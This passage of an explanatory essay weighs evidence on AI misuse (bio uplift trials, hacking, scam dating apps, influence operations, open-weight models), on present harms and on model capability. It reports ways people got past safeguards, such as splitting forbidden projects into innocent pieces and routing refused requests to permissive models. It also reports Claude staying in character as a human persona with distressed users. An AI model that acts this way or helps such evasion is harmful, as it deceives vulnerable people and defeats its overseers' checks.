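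Given the trial's results, a very large effect on these tasks is unlikely, but a modest one is quite possible. The trial was too small to detect a change like the one in the invented example. If models raised the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.5 percent, a trial of this size would probably end with no successes in either group.

Uplift looks much larger when the work is done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had models with novices who had only the internet, on written questions and coding problems in biology. Models raised accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, or about three and a half times as high. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. On one coding task, models raised the average score from 0.17 to 0.78. The exception was a virology test with long-form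 answers, on which the two groups did about equally well.

Manual skill, which people don't learn by reading, explains part of the gap between these studies. But the models were also less helpful in the laboratory than their test scores suggested. Hong and colleagues found that the models often recommended the wrong materials, and that participants both with and without models named YouTube as their most useful resource. Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to see them as less helpful, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped. Hong and colleagues say few researchers have studied whether models' strong test scores carry over to physical laboratories, citing the *International AI Safety Report 2026* among other sources.

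The models in the trial were about eighteen months old by December 2026. Anthropic writes that its 2025 models were clearly well below the level needed to help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It no longer gives that assurance about its current models, because "the evidence is no longer certain", and it has put stronger restrictions on them. This admission of uncertainty is weaker than evidence that the models are dangerous.

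Anthropic also described five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. It does not claim that any of them meant harm. The scientists worked at institutions in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service, and they used relays and false accounts to get access. In a case involving bird flu, the company's filters had limited the researcher to older, weaker models, and Anthropic judged the help mainly clerical. In another, Claude Opus 5 drafted a scientist's entire grant application for research on pox viruses in about an hour. The filters did not block this, partly because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.

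These scientists already had training and laboratories, so we can learn little about them from a trial with undergraduates. Claude mostly saved them time. Saving an hour on a grant application brings nobody much closer to a weapon, but similar savings across a whole research programme could matter a good deal. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

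### Hacking

Evidence of harm is much easier to find in hacking. In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, about a Chinese state-sponsored group it had caught using Claude two months earlier. By September 2026 the company was reporting that every class of attacker it investigated had adopted the same method, in which the AI carries out much of the attack and people choose the targets.

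In one of the new cases, a single politically motivated hacker targeted 42 organisations, got inside at least 14 of them and built a searchable service on the dark web that exposed the names of people linked to a political movement. In another, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment, broke into a software company and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. They also collected login tokens for more than 40 corporate accounts in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all of the work. A Russian espionage operation targeted more than 20 organisations and used agents to rebuild its tools whenever security products detected them.

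Anthropic concludes that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state operations and lone individuals. The cases are consistent with that conclusion but cannot establish it, because the company chose them for being notable and says they are not typical misuse. ShinyHunters was also already known for large thefts. None of the operations depended on a technique new to defenders, and in several of the most serious breaches a person directed every step. But one person could do more in a day. In the formula's terms, the models mainly raised the number of attempts, though they probably also raised the chance of success for less skilled attackers.

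Anthropic also reports that it found no malicious hacking with its most powerful models, Fable and Mythos, which have stronger safeguards. The finding is favorable to Anthropic, which sells the models, and outsiders cannot inspect the logs. But Anthropic has also published cases in which its safeguards failed, including many where the user split a forbidden project into innocent-looking pieces.

An earlier Anthropic report gives a broader count, covering 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About 560 of them (67.3 percent) used AI to write malware, according to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The count shows what these attackers wanted from the model, but not how many victims they reached or how many of the attackers would have found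 the malware elsewhere.

### Fraud

Scammers often have to talk to their victims at length, and language models can do this cheaply. Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio had built more than 20 dating apps and filled them with invented people played by Claude. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas talked to at least 25,000 real users and sent about 2.36 million messages. The apps advertised their members as human and charged users to keep chatting.

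That comes to nearly 170,000 messages a day. Someone who typed one message a minute for eight hours would send 480, so the studio would have needed around 350 full-time writers to match it. The comparison is rough, but it shows that the model helped by cutting most of the payroll for an old trick. The studio still hired real people for live video calls and mixed them into the feed, about one for every three personas.

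Claude almost never refused, because the studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app. In some conversations, users disclosed serious illness or acute distress. Claude occasionally noted the harm in its written reasoning but stayed in character.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes similar cases, in which scammers used ChatGPT to produce messages that "might be more engaging" and less obviously the work of a non-native speaker. Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks* adds that one operation in Cambodia ran a fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia, using both chatbots and staff who wrote prompts by hand. These reports establish that fraudsters use models, but not whether models help them steal more than they would have with scripts and cheap labour. Finding that out would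 require comparing the takings of similar scams with and without AI.

### Influence campaigns

Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations for OpenAI, said in a 2024 interview published by KQED that AI could help propagandists produce more content and translate it better, but did not solve their main problem, distribution. He said content achieves little without a credible way to get it in front of people.

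The 2026 cases mostly support this. Anthropic described nine influence operations and found that most of the content drew little or no genuine engagement. In the clearest example, a French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and more than 250 fake accounts promoted them. Anthropic placed this operation in the second-lowest of six categories on the Breakout Scale, which ranks operations by how far they spread beyond their own accounts. Anthropic detected and closed several operations before they could build an audience, which may explain some of the low engagement.

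The operations that did reach people already had an outlet. A Russian operation in the Central African Republic rated a four on the same scale because it supplied a radio station that broadcast every day. According to OpenAI, a Russian campaign built around a website of misattributed academic work was elaborate but appears to have reached relatively small audiences.

In October 2026 OpenAI reported on two more campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, writes that the Russian operators set up a fake research centre in Latin America and hired local staff, who apparently did not know whom they were working for. The staff seem to have written much of what the centre published. The operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents, some of which spread widely enough to prompt official denials.

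AI-made fakes were a minority of the Russian operatives' work, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). They mostly used ChatGPT to write progress reports for their superiors. In one report they described impersonating an education authority in Peru and tricking schools into holding events that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. A Peruvian outlet confirmed one such event. A Polish news story about it then prompted a member of the European Parliament to propose an entry ban on Bandera's supporters. OpenAI called this the widest-reaching influence operation it had come across. But the operation achieved that reach through impersonation, and ChatGPT's known contribution was writing it up afterwards. OpenAI also found that the operatives had claimed credit for events they did not cause.

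The Iranian campaign is better evidence of uplift. Its operators invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitches, and placed nearly 100 pieces in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. Their batches of social media comments drew few likes, views or replies. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the model helped them write prose authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that a similar Iranian operation would have struggled to do this a few years earlier. So AI can help propagandists get published in outlets that already have an audience, though neither publication nor an outlet's follower count shows that any reader changed their mind.

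A company has an interest in reporting that misuse of its product achieved little. In this case, outsiders can check part of the claim because the articles and comments were public. NBC News, for example, counted at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors in the Middle East Monitor.

### What open-weight models change

OpenAI and Anthropic can investigate these people because their models run on company servers. When a developer publishes a model's weights (its trained parameters), anyone can run the model on their own machines and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall it or cut off a user's access.

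The difference is smaller in practice than it sounds, because banned users can get around bans. The operator of a platform that served virologists regained access within days of losing its accounts, and had software that sent any request Claude would refuse to a more permissive model. Still, Anthropic's filters had blocked the requests that first drew the company's attention, and the platform's developers treated the refusals as a problem for their customers. In Mali, a customer used Claude to design a surveillance system covering roughly 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, but the finished system runs on local models that the company cannot control.

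How much open-weight models add to the risk depends on how far they trail the best closed models. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that they were six to seven months behind in hacking ability. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, based this on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that scored as well as the best closed models had half a year earlier. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Both estimates suggest that an attacker without access to a new closed model will usually have a comparable open one within a year.

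A model does not have to be the best to be useful to an attacker. Software makers often publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users, so an attacker who can work out the flaw from the fix has a short time to exploit it. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave GLM 5.3 published fixes for the Firefox browser, and the model produced working attacks on six releases at roughly $1,000 each. More than 200 million people use Firefox, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Lee's test was controlled and harmed nobody, but a small-time criminal could afford $1,000 for an attack.

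*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, December 2026) reported that the two models performed similarly on three simulated computer networks built for testing attacks, though neither completed the hardest network. Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5 in June, and the Chinese company Moonshot had published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach that level. AISI had seen closed models' hacking ability jump sharply in the spring, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

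A developer can catch up through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic found in its experiments that the model being trained can pick up dangerous hacking or biology skills even when those answers contain little about either subject. The original model's safeguards do not carry over. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this finding, since it accuses Moonshot and other Chinese companies of copying Claude in this way, but such a transfer of skills is to be expected if hacking depends largely on general skill at programming and planning.

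Publishing weights has benefits too. AISI lists private hosting, adaptation to particular tasks, open collaboration and some safety research. Defenders can run the same models to find holes in their own software. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered the subject after "Black October", a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that some took as the moment when AI's hacking risks became real. He noted that incident responders were strained but considered this a sign that the system was working. A rise in disclosures is ambiguous, because disclosures would also rise if defenders were using AI to find flaws before criminals do.

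### Are skill, materials and distribution the real obstacles?

The evidence so far largely supports the sceptics when it comes to novices who want to make a biological weapon. Hong and colleagues gave participants a laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention, and about 95 percent of those with access to models still failed to complete the core tasks. The sceptics' case is weaker for an attacker who has more than eight weeks, and for anyone using the models of late 2026, which no comparable trial has tested.

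The reply is much less reassuring about people who already have the skill and the equipment. In one of Anthropic's cases, a group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of human engineers to write guidance software for rockets. The group had the hardware and knew how to use it. Its test launch appears to have failed, and within hours the group was asking Claude why. Physical obstacles clearly slowed the group down, but it lacked software engineering, which a model can supply.

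The sceptical reply is weakest for hacking. Materials are hardly an obstacle, since an attacker needs only a computer, an internet connection and access to a model. Skill used to be a large obstacle, but models now provide it. The attackers in Anthropic's cases still chose their own targets and worked out how to turn stolen data into money, but models did the work that used to take a team of specialists.

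Fraud falls somewhere in between. The dating-app studio had to get past the app stores' reviewers, collect payments and hire people to appear on video, and each step gave someone a chance to stop it. But once the apps were in the stores, finding one more victim cost almost nothing.

In influence campaigns, the obstacle is reaching an audience. This is hard for operators who have only fake accounts, but not for a government with its own broadcaster. The Iranian articles show that a persistent operator can also sometimes get material past an editor.

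Biology still deserves more attention than the number of likely attackers would suggest, because one successful attack could do more damage than thousands of frauds. Lack of skill is not a complete barrier either. Nine of the 153 novices in the trial completed the core tasks, five of them without a model. The novices had a laboratory and a stock of materials, so controlling who can get these would protect against attackers with or without AI.

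## Which harms are already here, and does talk of extinction hide them?

Some critics think the argument over future takeovers and weapons distracts from harms that are already happening. The linguist Emily Bender, quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), summed up the companies' message as "look over here", which she thinks draws attention away from environmental destruction and exploited labour. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) that people were once again talking about existential risk while military AI systems "are already used to kill people".

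In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Timnit Gebru accused the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI of marketing faulty systems as superintelligent while lobbying to police themselves, so that nobody holds them liable under existing laws. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich.

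These critics have an advantage because people have already been hurt. But showing that AI caused the harm is often harder than showing that someone was hurt. As with uplift, the test is what would have happened without the AI, which is much clearer for some harms than for others.

### Chatbots and minors

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. According to her complaint, he had become deeply attached to one of its chatbots. Other families brought similar suits. On 12 October 2026 the company, once valued by investors at over $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy (Futurism, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Forty-two state attorneys general then objected to a sale of users' chats (TechSpot, *42 state attorneys general move to block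 Character.AI's sale of user chats*). The company has since said that the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18.

The chat logs in such a case can show what a chatbot told a child and whether it urged him to get help, but not whether he would have lived without it. The bankruptcy does not show that either. Suicide usually has several causes, and a teenager may turn to a chatbot because he is already in distress, so heavy use can be a symptom as well as a cause.

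Negligence is easier to argue, because a company that offers children intimate conversation should expect some of them to be in crisis. The suits also support part of Gebru's argument, since the families relied on ordinary liability law without having to wait for a new AI statute.

### The strike on Minab

The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026. Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

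Nobody disputes that the military used the system, but its part in this strike is unclear. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*

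Several different failures could explain these reports. The software might have selected the school as a target, or people might have given it an old record that wrongly listed the building as military. AI could also have contributed without making any error, by speeding up targeting. A thousand targets in a day is one every minute and a half, which leaves little time to check whether a building still matches its record, even with many teams working in parallel. The Pentagon's findings might show what happened, but it had not released them by 26 November.

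Shoker predicted this difficulty in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* in late February, just before the war started. She pointed out that outsiders cannot see into language models, defence agencies or conflict zones, so they have little hope of tracing what a model did in a war. Company policies don't help much. OpenAI prohibited all military use when she joined in 2021 and dropped the prohibition in 2024, and she thinks AI companies keep their public rules vague to preserve their options.

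### Missing office jobs

The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that Axios covered in *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and names AI as a possible cause.

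This is the weakest of the causal claims. The figure of 1.5 million is the gap between a projected trend and the actual number, so it depends on the years used to draw the trend. The starting date also weakens the claim, because in April 2023 ChatGPT was five months old and could replace very few office workers, although some employers may have held back on hiring because they expected it to improve. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom could explain part of the gap.

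AI adoption is also fairly modest for an effect of this size. Only about a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). A better test would compare hiring within the same firms for jobs that models can largely do and jobs they can't. Even with such a test, people who were never hired could rarely tell that AI was the reason, so this harm may be large and have hardly any identifiable victims.

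### Deepfakes

There is little doubt about what causes the harm in sexual deepfakes, because the picture a model makes is itself the injury. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated in January 2026 that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days (about 190 a minute), including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. People could fake such pictures with ordinary editing software long before, but it took skill and time. A user had to request each image, so these cases also belong to the misuse account.

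Political deepfakes are harder to assess. Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads...* reports that spending on these advertisements in the 2026 US midterm elections was more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024. The increase is so large partly because the implied 2024 total is only about $60,000. Many of the advertisements were not deceptive, since campaigns also used AI in place of stock footage, but Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads...* describes one that showed a fabricated monologue by a Texas Senate candidate. It also reports that the Wesleyan Media Project found 220 AI-made videos, more than 70 percent of which did not disclose the use of AI.

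These figures show who paid and what they made, but they don't measure the effect on votes. A candidate has a grievance when someone fabricates their words, whatever the election result.

### What the distraction claim says

A person can accept all of this and still worry about extinction. According to the distraction claim, the two concerns compete, because attention and political effort are limited and warnings about extinction use up some that would otherwise go to present harms. If so, governments do less about present harms than they would without the warnings. This is a claim about effects, so it could be true even if everyone who gives the warnings is sincere.

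The third step is the doubtful one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that extinction's share of all attention to AI rises from 10 to 30 percent. If total attention stays the same, the other AI issues together lose 22 percent of the attention they had. But if the warnings also bring new people to the subject and the total grows by more than about 29 percent, the other issues get more attention than before. Heavy coverage of extinction is therefore not enough to show that other issues are losing attention.

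Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, broke down the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms into the effects critics attribute to such talk, such as more hype and investment, and policy debates that technology executives dominate. For each effect, they asked whether it had happened, whether extinction talk had caused it and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI, for example, grew almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is the simpler explanation, since it could have produced both the investment and the alarm. They conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, though they accept there may be some trade-offs. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, so he has an interest in that conclusion.

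Companies can also find it convenient to talk about present harms. Swoboda and colleagues cite Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, among those who said current problems deserved full attention. Meta was releasing open-weight models at the time and had its own reasons to play down speculation about catastrophe.

### The comparison with tobacco

The best-known historical comparison is with the tobacco industry, and comes from AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decision-making. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) describes a meeting of the heads of several US cigarette companies at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953. They decided to respond to evidence that smoking was dangerous by asking for more research instead of fighting it directly, and other industries later copied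 them. He argues that AI executives have a new strategy of talking about much bigger future harms more than disputing present ones. In his view, this makes the present harms look small and suggests that only the technology's makers can control it. He notes that even the nuclear industry always played down the danger of its reactors.

The contrast is real, but Kayser-Bril's evidence about motive is mostly timing. In early 2023 European politicians were negotiating the AI Act, which threatened the companies' profits, and the talk of extinction spread that spring. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the wording of the extinction statement and praised voluntary rules in the United States. She later pushed to weaken the Act. Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that the executives noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it than that they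 followed a plan, which he does not claim to have found.

He also says that none of the executives who called for a moratorium in March 2023 observed it. That criticism is fair to make of Musk, who started xAI that year, but it doesn't apply to the heads of the leading labs, who had not signed the call.

Swoboda and colleagues point out that such a strategy is risky because frightened politicians may regulate more. It is also not much use in court. Kayser-Bril reports that when Meta and YouTube defended themselves in March 2026 against the charge of designing addictive products, their experts said the evidence was too weak, much as the cigarette companies had done.

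### What extinction headlines do to readers

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the best direct test of whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. The survey experiments appeared in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, and covered 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans.

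One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short opening text. A second group read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much impact they would have.

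The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines. The adjusted *p*-value accounts for the number of tests the researchers ran, and an effect is conventionally considered significant if this value is below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
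| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If extinction headlines distracted readers from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should fall, but only one rating did. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. There was no such drop in Study 3, which was larger and had participants rate every statement instead of one of each kind. Its participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones,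 whichever headlines they had read.

The experiments are decent evidence against a large effect on readers, but the paper's title is more definite than its results. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich announcement, where she said that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" coming at the expense of present problems.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and campaign organisations, argue that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement. They found that concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Activists who care only about extinction might therefore do better to talk about how chatbots affect children.

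### Why a survey of readers cannot settle it

In the ratings shown in the table, a participant could give both kinds of harm a nine out of ten, but a parliamentary committee that spends an afternoon on superintelligence can't use the same afternoon to discuss hiring software. If distraction happens because time and money run out, an experiment can't detect it unless participants have to divide a limited amount of one or the other. The experiments also measured opinions after a handful of headlines, whereas lawmakers have heard these warnings for years, often from executives in person. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) express a similar reservation in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, noting that the result leaves open what happens to agenda-setting, funding and the attention of regulators.

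Talk of extinction could also distract from present harms by changing what "safety" means, even if nobody's level of concern changes. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) warns that if the word comes to cover only future catastrophes, developers can talk about safety while resisting effective regulation. Similarly, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that changed ideas of acceptable risk have weakened long-established engineering standards, under which many AI systems would be too unsafe for military use. After Minab, that possibility deserves more attention than a half-point shift on a survey scale.

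*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort the negative effects of AI described in 12,385 articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. In the United States, 37.3 percent of the articles covered social, economic or environmental harm, and 20 percent covered failures and limitations of AI systems. The second category includes extinction but also chatbots with weak guardrails, so extinction's own share must be below 20 percent. The sample leaves out most articles behind paywalls. The study shows that extinction did not dominate the news in those years, but not how much coverage present harms would have had without talk of extinction.

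### What lawmakers did

The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is mainly about lawmaking, where the evidence is mixed. Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit concentrated on existential risk, which supports the claim. In California, however, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly on the grounds that it overlooked the dangers of smaller, specialised systems. Swoboda and colleagues cite this as evidence that politicians can hear warnings about future risks and still legislate against current harms.

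The European Union's 2026 amendment to its AI Act, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July. It bans AI-generated child sexual abuse material and "nudification" apps, which turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. The ban began to apply on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The same amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which companies had been due to meet in August 2026 and August 2027. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *The National Law Review*'s *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. These duties cover uses such as choosing job applicants and judging who can get credit, where a bad system can already do people serious harm.

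The Act's separate duties for makers of general-purpose models, which include managing extreme risks from the most powerful ones, started on time in August 2025. That can be used to argue that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. But the Commission justified the postponement by saying that technical standards were not ready and that businesses needed simpler rules. Neither reason concerns extinction, and companies that build or buy high-risk systems had plenty of reason to want a delay even if nobody had mentioned it. The amendment also became law before the wave of warnings in September 2026, so it cannot show how lawmakers responded to those.

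The visibility of the victims better explains the two halves of the amendment. The Grok images caused an outcry in January, and a ban was law by July. Someone rejected by a faulty hiring system usually never finds out, so they have little reason to complain to a member of parliament.

Fight for the Future's *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) shows that concern about present harms need not compete with concern about extinction. The group campaigns against AI in surveillance and warfare and does not trust AI companies' motives. When the companies' chief executives issued new warnings that September, its director, Evan Greer, responded by demanding strict regulation that would hold companies accountable for harm they had already done and prevent future harm.

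## Are language models capable enough for the warnings to be plausible?

The existential account, and much of the misuse account, assumes that language models are very capable or soon will be. If the technology were close to its limits, the warnings would be wrong, however sincere. Critics have three main reasons for thinking the warnings overrate the models: they handle words without understanding them, they have too little knowledge of the physical world, and even a highly capable model has no power until people give it some.

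### Words without meaning

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors coined the phrase "stochastic parrots" in their 2021 paper "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". "Stochastic" means governed by chance. They argued that a language model strings words together according to how words combined in its training text, without reference to their meaning. In their view, readers supply the meaning because they are used to text written by someone who meant something by it.

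Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller had illustrated the point a year earlier with a story about an octopus. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. The octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and starts answering in place of one of the people. It manages small talk well. Then the other person, facing an angry bear, asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus cannot help because it has never seen a bear or a stick. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and Alex Hanna apply the same reasoning to current chatbots, which they call "synthetic text extruding machines".

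The octopus story suggests that language models do not understand language and that they will fail when a problem goes beyond the text they have seen. Unsolved problems in mathematics are a good test of the second claim, because nobody has written the answers down. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids move. It is one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set that carry a million dollars each. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

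AI systems produced more mathematical proofs in November. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) describes a research system, running on an unreleased Anthropic model, that proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing by the third day of work. *Claude claims a math proof as AI agents reshape research* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic posted a formal proof, credited to a Claude model, that VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem. The proof is in Lean, a programming language whose checker rejects a proof if any step fails to follow. An OpenAI system produced a 1,147-page proof about Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces between particles. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed a second version, written in Lean.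 With a Lean proof, people still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one they wanted proved, but they no longer have to trust the model's reasoning.

These results refute the prediction that models cannot get beyond their training text. The models may have produced them by recombining known techniques, but most mathematicians work that way too. Post-training also rewards models for programs that run and answers that are correct, so unlike the octopus, they now learn from whether their output works as well as from the form of text.

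The results do not settle whether a model *understands* its proof. Bender could accept every one of them and still deny that the model means anything by what it writes. But that would do little to reassure anyone worried about danger, because a program that breaks into a bank works just as well if the model that wrote it understood nothing.

### The physical world

Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and led AI research at Meta for years. He argues that language models lack a usable world model, an internal picture of how things behave that would let them predict the effects of their actions. A small child learns that unsupported objects fall by watching and touching things. LeCun thinks text contains too little of this knowledge, and that no amount of extra text will make up for it. He left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that builds an alternative,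 which gives him a financial interest in the claim. He was already making the claim long before then.

In a 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Yann LeCun said that a model trained on text would never learn, for example, that pushing a table also moves the objects on it. Later chatbots answered such questions easily. Apparently people either describe such things in writing or write enough for a model to infer them.

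LeCun also has a mathematical argument, which implies that long tasks should be hopeless for language models. Let *e* be the chance that any one token takes an answer off course. If nothing brings it back, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that probability is 37 percent after 1,000 tokens and less than one in 20,000 after 10,000.

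The argument's weak point is its assumption that a model cannot recover from a mistake. An agent can recover by running its program, reading the error message and fixing the fault. If it catches 99 percent of its mistakes, its chance of getting through 10,000 tokens correctly is about 90 percent. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete by how long those tasks take a skilled person. Todd writes that most forecasters expected models to complete three-hour tasks with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026. Models reached that level in April.

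LeCun's objection is still serious for robots. A model's ability to write proofs and programs is almost no evidence about whether it could control a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen. An AI system that could not do such physical work would need people to keep its power stations running, which would make a takeover harder. This limitation is much less of an obstacle to fraud or hacking, which require no physical work.

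### What forecasters expected

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, who had argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. The forecasts came from Todd himself, AI researchers, superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting world events) and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development and reaches superintelligence during 2027.

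| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves an open problem on the level of the Millennium problems | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | OpenAI published a solution in September 2026 |
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
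| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Largest AI company's annualised revenue in September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |
| Effects on GDP and employment | No large effects yet (Todd and most forecasters) | No large effects yet |

Todd had given AI a 7 percent chance of solving a problem like these by the end of 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted something close to the mathematical results, and Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

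In Todd's judgement, superforecasters and the general public were furthest off, because they underestimated the pace of progress. Company leaders overestimated it slightly, as things they expected within six months tended to take six to 18. This is awkward for the hype account, because people with no AI to sell misjudged the pace by more than the executives who exaggerated it.

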